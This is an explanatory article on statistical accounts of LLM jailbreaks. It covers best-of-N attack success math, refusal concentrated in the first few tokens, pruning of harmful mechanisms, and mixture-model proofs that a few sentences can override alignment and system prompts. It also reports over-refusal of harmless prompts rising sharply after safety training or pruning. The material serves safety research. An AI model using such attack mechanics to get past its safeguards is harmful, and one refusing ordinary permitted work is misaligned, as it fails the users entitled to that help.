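# Statistical explanations of why jailbreaks succeed against aligned language models

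## What is a jailbreak, and how is its success measured?

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a harmful answer it was trained not to give. Users of early chatbots found jailbreaks by hand, often by giving a cover story for a request, and researchers have since automated much of the search.

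Statistical explanations of jailbreaks start from the fact that a language model normally draws its answer to a prompt at random from a probability distribution. On this view, training makes harmful answers improbable but not impossible, and changing the wording of a prompt can raise or lower their probability. An attacker who keeps trying may therefore get a harmful answer that would almost never appear in a single test. How well this account fits the evidence depends on a few definitions that papers often use loosely.

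### Language models as probability distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of a whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y1 to yk:

P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yk | x, y1, …, yk−1)

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, accordingly treat a model as a map from prompts to distributions over answers.

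Pretraining sets the model's probabilities by fitting it to a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) note in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the resulting model imitates its sources, including toxic ones, and follows instructions poorly. Alignment training then makes the model helpful and trains it to refuse harmful requests, commonly by raising the probability of answers that human raters prefer and lowering that of answers they reject. This stage starts from a fixed copy of the model, called the reference model, and usually penalizes moving far from it.

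Software generates an answer by drawing tokens one at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one token is 99 times as likely as the only alternative at T = 1, it is about 10 times as likely at T = 2 and about 9,800 times as likely at T = 0.5. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle a prompt gets the same answer every time.

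### From one attempt to a success rate

A request is the harmful thing an attacker wants from the model, whatever the wording. A prompt is the exact text the attacker sends, and one request can be written as many different prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt as a pipeline in which an attacker turns the request into a prompt, the model answers, and a judge marks the answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. An attempt counts as a success when the judge marks the answer 1, though judges make mistakes.

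The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one pass through this pipeline ends in a 1, for a given request and attack. It covers the randomness of both the attacker and the model. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed prompt yields the harmful behaviour when the model answers once, so it covers only the model's randomness. The difference shows up in repeated sampling attacks, which make many randomly varied attempts at the same request until one works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues studied such an attack and found that a successful prompt, when sent again, produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so many of those prompts had worked partly by luck.

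The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests in a test set on which an attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts the goals attackers reached, not the attacks that worked. The name also doesn't specify how many attempts were allowed per request. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of up to N attempts succeeds. The failure rate is 1 minus ASR@N.

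Comparing attack success rates can be misleading if the number of attempts per request, N, is left out. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier paper in which one attack scored 89% against a Llama 2 model and another scored 31%. The 89% score counted a request as a success if any of 392 sampled answers succeeded, while the 31% score was based on one answer per request.

For one request the effect of repetition is easy to derive. Suppose that the attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

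ASR@N for one request = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| p | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 63.4% | 99.996% |

With p = 0.001, a single attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, but at least one of 1,000 attempts will probably succeed. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% at about 693 attempts. When p is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the result depends almost entirely on the product pN. If a developer cuts p tenfold, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

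Both assumptions can fail. If an attacker learns from each reply, the attempts are not independent. Requests also differ in p, so the ASR@N of a whole test set is an average of many such curves and has a different shape from any one of them.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that repeated sampling can produce successes without any attack. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to a small Llama 2 model at temperature 0.8. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests had at least one success according to a language-model judge, and all of them did according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases. They caution that the result does not reveal p, the probability that a single answer succeeds. An ASR@100 of 50% would follow if every request had p of about 0.7%, but also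 if half the requests had p = 10% and the other half could never succeed.

### What the test sets contain

Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 requests from AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. AdvBench consists of a list of harmful strings, which are statements an attacker might try to make a model produce, and a list of harmful behaviours, written as instructions. Most jailbreak papers use the name to mean the second list, which has 520 entries according to *Beware of Your Po!* (2025). Zou and colleagues wrote a few dozen examples by hand and had a language model without safety training generate more. This left near-duplicates, so later researchers often use a subset of 50. With 50 requests, each additional success raises the ASR by two percentage points.

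Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a broader collection. They condensed the usage policies of several AI companies into a summary and then wrote 510 behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. These fall into seven subject categories, among them cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and copyright violation. A separate classification goes by form:

- 200 standard behaviours, which are short direct requests
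- 100 contextual behaviours, which come with a longer passage of background
- 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for protected text
- 110 multimodal behaviours, which include an image

HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 100 behaviours for tuning and 410 for testing. Its protocol uses greedy decoding, so the elicitation probability of any prompt is 0 or 1 and rare answers never appear. Hughes and colleagues used 159 of the standard test behaviours but sampled at temperature 1. An attack success rate (ASR) "on HarmBench" can therefore refer to quite different experiments.

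The baseline is not zero either. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of public safety-test scores, reports a pass rate of 0.67 on HarmBench's text items, counting a pass only when every judge gave a perfect score. The rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on the easier data sets in the same collection.

### Existence, findability and rate

Saying that a model can be jailbroken may mean that some prompt would make it misbehave, that an attacker could find such a prompt with reasonable effort, or that a particular attack succeeds on a certain share of a test set. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

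Carlini and colleagues tested whether automated search methods could find attacks that were known to exist. Using GPT-2, an early model with no alignment training, they searched by brute force for short inputs that made the model produce a rare but harmless token. They then gave two of the best automated methods of the time the same problems, each of which had a known solution. The stronger method solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. A failed attack may therefore reflect a weak search more than a robust model. This conclusion still holds, although search methods have improved since these 2023 results.

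The money and time needed to find a jailbreak vary widely between models. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Its estimates, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), differed by more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across many harmful requests, at an estimated cost of less than $14,000. Less than $300 was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for Grok 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that the work took more and more expert time for some models and categories of request. Computer Weekly reported that the time rose from minutes to several hours across model generations.

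Hughes and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, after 10,000 attempts per request. This figure applies only to the attack, attempt budget, judge and list of requests they used. It does not establish whether a jailbreak exists for the remaining 22% of requests.

One genuine success proves that a jailbreak exists for that request, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as an "existence proof" even where it is useless as a measurement. Failures prove much less. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the probability of success per attempt, p, could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty.

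Different theories address different claims about jailbreaks. Worst-case theorems, such as the one Su and colleagues prove, assume certain properties of a model and show that some prompt must defeat it, usually without identifying the prompt or estimating how much search it would take to find it. Theories that treat the prompt as evidence can also predict how the elicitation probability changes with the prompt. Predicting how easily an attacker can find a jailbreak requires a theory of search, with assumptions about what the attacker learns from each reply. Forecasts of ASR@N come from models of how p varies between requests, and these models assume that jailbreaks exist.

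### The analogy with image classifiers

Much of the early theory came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network err. In the standard case, an attacker changes each pixel of an image by a tiny amount, commonly at most 8/255 of its range, and a classifier mislabels the picture even though it looks unchanged to a person. Researchers could define this problem exactly. The attacker may choose any image within a small ball around the original, and succeeds if the label changes. Researchers could also prove that, with some defences, no image in the ball changes the label.

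Adversarial attacks on image classifiers are a poor model for jailbreaks, although they were the obvious one to borrow in 2023, with a decade of methods behind them. Those attacks were limited to a small ball of changes around the original image because the right label depends on the image. As Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position*, replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreak need not stay near any starting text. Success is also harder to determine, because "harmful" has no formal definition comparable to that of a wrong label.

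A reader can see any change to a prompt, so an attacker cannot be limited to invisible changes. Su and colleagues repair the analogy by splitting a prompt into a concept, which carries the content of the request, and a query, which carries the phrasing around it, and by letting the attacker vary only the query. This setup makes theorems possible but assumes that phrasing and content can be separated cleanly.

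### Mixtures, Bayes' rule and KL divergence

Most theorists measure a jailbreak's effect by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, because the limit on pixel changes used for image attacks doesn't apply to text.

A mixture model represents a distribution as a weighted sum of other distributions. Suppose a language model's text behaves as if it came from one of two sources, an ill-behaved one with weight 0.01 and a well-behaved one with weight 0.99. The ill-behaved source is rude in 50% of its replies, and the well-behaved source is rude in 5% of its replies. The chance that the first reply is rude is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5.5%.

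Bayes' rule gives the change in those weights when evidence arrives. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of the ill-behaved source are 1 to 99. A rude reply is ten times as likely under that source, so one rude reply raises the odds to 10 to 99. A second raises them to 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50%. This assumes that replies are independent once the source is fixed. After these two replies, the chance that the next one is rude has risen from 5.5% to about 28%, although neither source has changed.

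KL divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes x, and the unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and infinite when some outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. In the example, the divergence of the ill-behaved source from the well-behaved one is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is about 0.49 nats.

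The 0.83 is the average amount by which each reply from the ill-behaved source raises the log odds in that source's favour. The odds begin at 1 to 99, which is 4.6 nats short of even, so it takes on average between five and six such replies, counting both rude and civil ones, to reach even odds. KL divergence also appears in both stages of training. Pretraining in effect minimises the divergence between the distribution behind the training text and the model, as Su and colleagues note, and the usual penalty in alignment training is the divergence of the model from the reference model.

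## Why does alignment training make harmful answers rare but not impossible?

Even perfect alignment training would leave some probability on every answer the reference model could give, because it penalizes moving away from that model. Real training is imperfect and mostly changes how an answer begins. In 2026, researchers found that they could remove much of the harmful behaviour it leaves behind.

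### The optimum under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first build a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as human raters would. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The reference model at this stage is usually one that they have already trained on example answers, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. For a given prompt, let Q(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y, P(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. The standard objective is to choose P so as to maximise

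average of r(y) under P − b × KL(P‖Q)

where b is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

The best P has an exact formula. Define a new distribution T by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

T(y) = Q(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Here Z is the sum of Q(y) × exp(r(y)/b) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = b ln[T(y)/Q(y)] + b ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels Q and leaves

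b ln Z − b × KL(P‖T)

Only the second term depends on P, and this penalty is zero only when P equals T, so the objective is highest there. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula using Lagrange multipliers and credits it to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reads the formula as a form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/b) in place of the likelihood. For a harmful answer h and a safe answer s, the odds form is

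T(h)/T(s) = Q(h)/Q(s) × exp([r(h) − r(s)]/b)

The exponential factor can be tiny but never zero, so an answer that is possible under the reference model stays possible at the optimum. Su and colleagues make this point about harmful answers, and it led them to propose a modified training objective.

Suppose that before training a model gives harmful and safe answers equally often, that safe answers earn 1 more unit of reward, and that b is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(−10), which brings its probability down from 0.5 to about 0.000045. In 10,000 independent samples, the chance of at least one harmful answer is still about 36%. The result is very sensitive to b, because halving b squares the odds:

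| b | Probability of a harmful answer | Chance of at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 0.002% |

The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, many of the algorithms in use optimise approximations to the objective. The calculation also assumes finite rewards, since an infinitely negative reward would reduce an answer's probability to zero. The 36% figure also assumes independent samples.

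The first of these assumptions matters most, because the objective barely rewards keeping the last trace of harmful probability. In the example with b = 0.1, a model that never gave a harmful answer would fall short of the optimum by only about 0.0000045 units of reward, which is too small a difference to detect in any practical training run. An imperfectly trained model could easily end up with a harmful probability well above or well below the formula's value.

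Language models compute token probabilities with exponentials, so in principle every string of text has a probability above zero, whatever the training. Calling a harmful answer "possible" is therefore not very informative on its own. An attacker cares whether the probability left after training is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the ability to produce harmful content survives alignment training intact and only becomes less likely to show. The claim relies on studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks, which found that such training redistributes existing abilities rather than creating new ones. Those studies did not measure harmful ability, so they support the claim only by analogy. Comparing models before and after alignment training provides more direct evidence.

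### Refusal in the first few tokens

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer very rare by lowering the probabilities of only its first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) presented evidence that alignment training had done this to the open models of the time.

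On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the aligned version of Llama 2 7B opened its answer with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology in 96.1% of cases. The base version, which had no alignment training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When researchers began its answers with a short refusal phrase, that figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Gemma 7B, a Google model, showed a similar drop. A model trained on ordinary text already tends to continue a refusal as a refusal, so alignment training need only supply the opening.

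Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When they supplied longer openings to harmful answers, the aligned models' attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to over 50%.

Their explanation is that training rarely includes answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. People who write example answers hardly ever write one like this. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

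The KL-penalised optimum explains only part of this pattern. If every way of continuing a harmful opening earned the same low reward, the reward factor would cancel, and the optimal model would continue exactly as the reference model does. But a model can also break off and refuse. Suppose the reference model does this 1% of the time after a certain harmful opening, and the reward model scores such an answer as safe. With a reward gap of 1 and b = 0.1, the optimal model would break off about 99.6% of the time. The models that Qi and colleagues tested broke off far less often, which suggests that they were not close to the optimum on text that rarely came up in training.

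A later explanation is based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts each of a model's parameters. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the gradient concentrates on the positions where an answer's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after them. Later tokens can't change the harmfulness score, so they contribute nothing to training.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive a similar result from the predictability of text. They assume that, for any ε > 0, the base model gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε once the refusal is long enough. The gradient of the model's token probabilities is then at most C√(2ε), where C is a constant, so it shrinks towards zero as the text becomes more predictable. The result applies to both training on example answers and direct preference optimisation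 (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. In two Llama base models, Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off. They describe values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, but at 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound no longer implies any weakening. The measurements show a tendency in the same direction as the theorem, which describes an idealised case.

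The divergence between aligned and base models also declines gradually in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two versions diverge by about 1.8 nats at early token positions and about 0.5 nats at late ones. Half a nat is a noticeable difference, so alignment training had changed the later tokens too, though less.

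Developers can also extend the change to later tokens in an answer. Qi and colleagues did this by adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. Bach and colleagues gave later tokens extra training and cut attack success rates by 48% to 98%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes after alignment. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction in log probability was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with a method that presents training examples in stages. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary training and about 8,000 times less likely with the staged method. Shallow refusal therefore results from common training recipes and is not an inevitable effect of the KL penalty.

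A model that continues a harmful answer may have detected the harm but failed to act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted models' answers by inserting the marker that normally opens a model's turn. The models' internal activity at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, even deep into an answer, and the interruption often led them to refuse.

### Models that reason before answering

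Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more room to consider whether to refuse. Deliberative alignment is one way to use this. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies a version in which a strong reasoning model receives written safety policies along with each prompt and produces a chain of reasoning and an answer. Developers filter out poor examples and train a smaller model on the rest without showing it the policies. They often then apply reinforcement learning.

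Pathmanathan and Huang combined seven teacher models with six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt, a substantial share of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer gave safe ones more than half the time. For these prompts, the probability of eliciting an unsafe answer was between 0 and 50%. A probabilistic account of jailbreaks predicts this behaviour, which a single sample per prompt would not have revealed.

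The trained student also resembled the base model (the student before safety training) more closely when it gave unsafe answers. The average per-token KL divergence between the two models was lower on unsafe answers than on safe ones. Their internal representations were also more similar on unsafe answers, and this similarity distinguished the two kinds of answer better than KL divergence did.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this finding to pick, from each set of eight answers, the one on which the two models' internal representations were least alike. This lowered attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% across three test sets. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were between 22% and 48%, so the traces were still present. Picking answers at random made almost no difference. The method also reduced scores on general ability tests by roughly 8% to 11%.

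These results fit the idea that unsafe answers come from a remnant of the base model, but they don't prove it. Similarity is a correlation, and the two groups of answers overlapped. The students were also small compared with leading commercial models.

Other studies have looked for the point where refusal breaks down. *First Token Matters* (2026) locates one failure at the start of the reasoning, where a model that has recognised a prompt as harmful still loses its tendency to refuse. A repair aimed at this point gave only limited protection against strong jailbreaks, probably because such prompts act earlier, by changing whether the model recognises the request as harmful at all. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognised harmful prompts and leaned towards refusal for most of their reasoning, but that this leaning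 dropped sharply just before the answer began. Even with longer reasoning, refusal evidently still depends on a few critical tokens.

Stronger safety training can also make reasoning models refuse more harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two such training methods on a model with 7 billion parameters. Both reached a perfect safety score when the harmful request appeared openly in a long text, but scored lower when the model had to piece the request together from fragments. The share of harmless prompts that the model refused rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and to 36.4% with the other.

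### An attempt to remove the harmful ability

All of these studies leave the model's harmful ability in place and examine how training suppresses it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the ability by pruning, which means setting selected parameters to zero.

They worked with aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. For each model they first disabled refusal and collected its answers to harmful requests from AdvBench. They then gave every parameter w a score:

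score = w × ∂L/∂w, where L = −ln P(harmful answer | prompt)

Setting w to zero changes L by roughly minus this score, so a strongly negative score marks a parameter that helps produce harmful answers. The researchers also scored parameters on ordinary instructions and kept those that mattered for them. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

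Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models with eight kinds of attack, mostly on HEx-PHI requests that they had not used for the pruning. A classifier rated each answer from 0 (a refusal or nothing harmful) to 1 (full and specific help). Pruning lowered the average score under every attack they report, but by very different amounts. One attack that combined translation with role-play lost over 99% of its effect on all three models. After further training on harmless data, which tends to weaken refusal, the pruned Qwen2.5 32B scored only 32% lower than the unpruned version. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size, and harmfulness did not change.

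The hardest test disabled refusal and also supplied the opening of a harmful answer. On AdvBench requests that were not used for pruning, the researchers found pruning settings that cut harmfulness under this attack by 92% to 97% while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than ten percentage points. Pruning was less effective on HEx-PHI, where the average harmfulness scores afterward were 0.35 for Llama, 0.13 for the 14B Qwen model and 0.46 for the 32B one. The unpruned Llama scored about 0.67, so pruning removed only about half of its harmfulness. When the pruned models failed to give a harmful answer, they often produced incoherent or repetitive text.

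The cost to ordinary ability was modest on most tests and largest on following instructions. It was much greater on harmless questions close to topics that models learn to refuse:

| Measure, before and after pruning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Average on language and reasoning tests | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Refusals of harmless financial questions | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 1.4% |
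| Apologies in reply to the same questions | 0% → 0% | 0% → 73.0% |

The removal was not permanent, since training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored part of the ability. However, a judge model rated the resulting answers less useful to a criminal than those of unpruned models with the same training. Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning disrupts the production of harmful answers but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Retraining a model this way requires access to its parameters, so the result does not show that a prompt alone could restore the ability.

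The study also suggests that alignment training does more than block an unchanged ability to produce harmful answers. When trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by at most five points, pruning cut harmfulness by 92% in the aligned Llama model but by less than 48% in its base version. The developers of OLMo 3 publish versions from each stage of training, which allowed a comparison of versions from before and after the DPO stage. With refusal disabled and a ten-point limit, pruning cut harmfulness by 38.5% in the earlier version and 94.1% in the later one. Alignment training seems to gather the parameters behind harmful answers into a group that is easier to remove. The researchers caution that they did not control the training themselves, so something else about these stages could be responsible.

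### What removal would mean for the theories

Several theories of jailbreaking depend on some harmful ability surviving alignment training. Su and colleagues' proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable explicitly assumes that alignment does not eliminate the harmful answers learned in pretraining. The pruned models still satisfy this assumption, given the scores that remained under the strongest attack. If a developer eliminated those answers from a model, the proof would not apply to it.

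Near-complete removal would affect the theories differently. If an attacker simply repeats attempts, a 10,000-fold cut in the success probability per attempt means the attacker needs about 10,000 times as many. A mixture model is far less sensitive. In the earlier example of rude and civil replies, cutting the ill-behaved source's starting weight 10,000-fold would raise the number of its replies needed for even odds only from five or six to about 17. The source would be unrecoverable only if its starting weight were exactly zero, because Bayes' rule can't raise a weight of zero.

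Mixture theories usually treat the sources as fixed and assume that training or prompting changes only their weights. But the incoherent text from pruned models suggests that pruning damages the harmful source itself. If so, a prompt could shift all the weight to that source and still get nothing useful.

Such gains would carry over to the KL-penalised optimum if developers pruned the reference model before alignment training. In the worked example, lowering the reference model's probability of a harmful answer from 50% to 0.5% would reduce the aligned model's chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples from 36% to about 0.2%.

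Average harmfulness scores don't show how much of the ability to give harmful answers remains for an attacker who keeps trying. Against some attacks, the pruned models averaged 0.001. That average could come from many slightly harmful answers or from one fully harmful answer in a thousand, which a patient attacker would probably find.

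## Can a prompt bring back behaviour that training made rare?

Under certain assumptions, a few sentences of the right text can bring back behaviour that training has made extremely rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) prove this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, using a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. The framework treats a language model as a mixture of components and a prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. The prompt length they prove sufficient grows with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. With the values they consider realistic, an attacker would need at most about three extra sentences if training made the behaviour a million times rarer.

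The proof is short, and most of the doubt is about its assumptions. Real models may not contain the kind of ill-behaved part it requires.

### Models as collections of characters

The mixture assumption grew out of an informal idea about personas. Many kinds of people wrote the text that models learn from, so a model predicts a passage better if its predictions depend on who seems to be writing. Wolf and colleagues cite Jacob Andreas, who presented evidence in 2022 that models infer the writer's traits from a prompt and continue in the same manner. They also cite Cleo Nardo, who in 2023 described a model as a superposition of personas. On this view, alignment training makes a polite and careful persona far more likely than the rest, and a jailbreak is text that fits another persona better.

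More recently, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour this account explains.

Measurements inside models give the idea some support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that responds most strongly to jailbreaks that try to change the assistant's character. A randomly chosen jailbreak of this kind activated the feature more than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 96% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time. The second result suggests that a change of persona explains only some jailbreaks.

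### Behaviour scores and the two components

Behavior Expectation Bounds deals with one type of behaviour at a time, such as politeness. A scoring function gives every sentence a value from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The model's expected score after a prompt is the average score of the sentences it might generate next, weighted by their probability. A well-aligned model starts close to +1, and an attacker wants a prompt that brings the expected score below zero.

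Wolf and colleagues write the distribution P of the model's text, before any prompt, as a mixture:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the starting weight of P₋. Alignment training makes α small but, for the reasons in the previous section, probably not zero. Some such split always exists, because one can sort the sources of a model's training text into a worse group and a better group. The theorem also needs two conditions that are much harder to meet:

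- After every possible prompt, the expected score of P₋ must be no higher than some negative number γ.
- P₋ must stay distinguishable from P₊. However many sentences P₋ has already produced, the KL divergence of its next sentence from that of P₊ must average more than a fixed number β.

### How a prompt shifts the weights

Bayes' rule gives the odds of the ill-behaved component after a prompt s:

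odds after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is large when the prompt is "more typical" of the ill-behaved component, as Wolf and colleagues put it in a short summary of their work. The ratio's logarithm is a sum with one term per sentence. If P₋ generates the sentences, each term averages more than β, so each sentence typically multiplies the odds by at least about e^β.

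Suppose that α is e^−20, or about two in a billion, and that every sentence adds exactly 10 nats of evidence. Suppose also that P₋ always scores −1 and P₊ always scores +1.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of P₋ | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | +1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.000045 | +0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99995 | −0.9999 |

Nearly all of the rise in the probability of bad behaviour happens between the prompt's first sentence and its third. The model would still look perfectly aligned to a tester who stopped after one sentence, even though the odds would already have risen about 22,000-fold.

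### How long a prompt is enough

Theorem 1 turns this mechanism into a guarantee. Over prompts of n sentences drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio averages more than βn. At least one prompt must therefore reach that value, since an average can't exceed every number that goes into it. For any prompt s, the model's expected score differs from that of P₋ by at most

2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s)

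A long enough prompt makes this difference smaller than any chosen margin ε. The model's expected score is then below γ + ε, and the theorem guarantees that some prompt achieves this with a length of

n = (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) / β sentences

For α = e^−20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the sum in brackets is 20 + 2.3 + 1.4, which gives about 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If training cuts α to e^−40, the result is about 4.4, or five sentences. Bad behaviour has become almost 500 million times rarer, and the attacker needs two more sentences. The evidence per sentence matters more:

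| β (nats per sentence) | Sentences for α = e^−20 | Sentences for α = e^−40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |

Wolf and colleagues see a "silver lining" in the fact that better-aligned models need longer prompts, because a cap on prompt length might protect them. But the proven lengths are upper limits, so a proof that five sentences are enough doesn't show that four would fail. A cap would also have to allow far more than five sentences for the model to stay useful.

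### Protective prompts, refusals and picking the safest answer

Wolf and colleagues apply the same calculation to common defences in three further theorems. Each defence increases the prompt length they can prove sufficient, but a long enough prompt still overcomes it.

In Theorem 2, the developer places a protective text, often called a system prompt, before whatever the user writes. Well-behaved text is evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to outweigh it. If the protective text has m sentences, the sufficient length grows by

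(β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that a well-behaved sentence gives for P₊, and σ² limits how much that evidence varies per sentence. The guarantee may fail with probability δ. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for a Llama 2 model, β′/β is 1.5 and σ/β is 0.35. If δ is 0.1, ten protective sentences would add about 20 sentences (15 + 3.5 + 1). For longer texts the first term dominates, so the extra length is roughly proportional to m.

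Theorem 3 covers conversations, where the model's own refusals have the same effect. An aligned model will probably refuse at first, and the refusal becomes part of the text that it continues. With the same values, a three-sentence refusal can offset about four and a half sentences of hostile text, before allowing for random variation. The theorem still guarantees that the attacker can succeed over enough turns, but it also assumes that P₋ gives every badly behaved sentence a higher probability than P₊ does, whatever came before.

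Theorem 4 covers a developer who generates n answers to each prompt and shows the user only the one with the best score. A bad answer gets through only if all n answers come from P₋, which happens with probability w^n, where w is the weight of P₋ after the prompt. The attacker must therefore push w closer to 1, which adds ln n to the sum in brackets. With n = 100 and β = 10, this lengthens the prompt by less than half a sentence. In the example with α = e^−20, three sentences are still enough.

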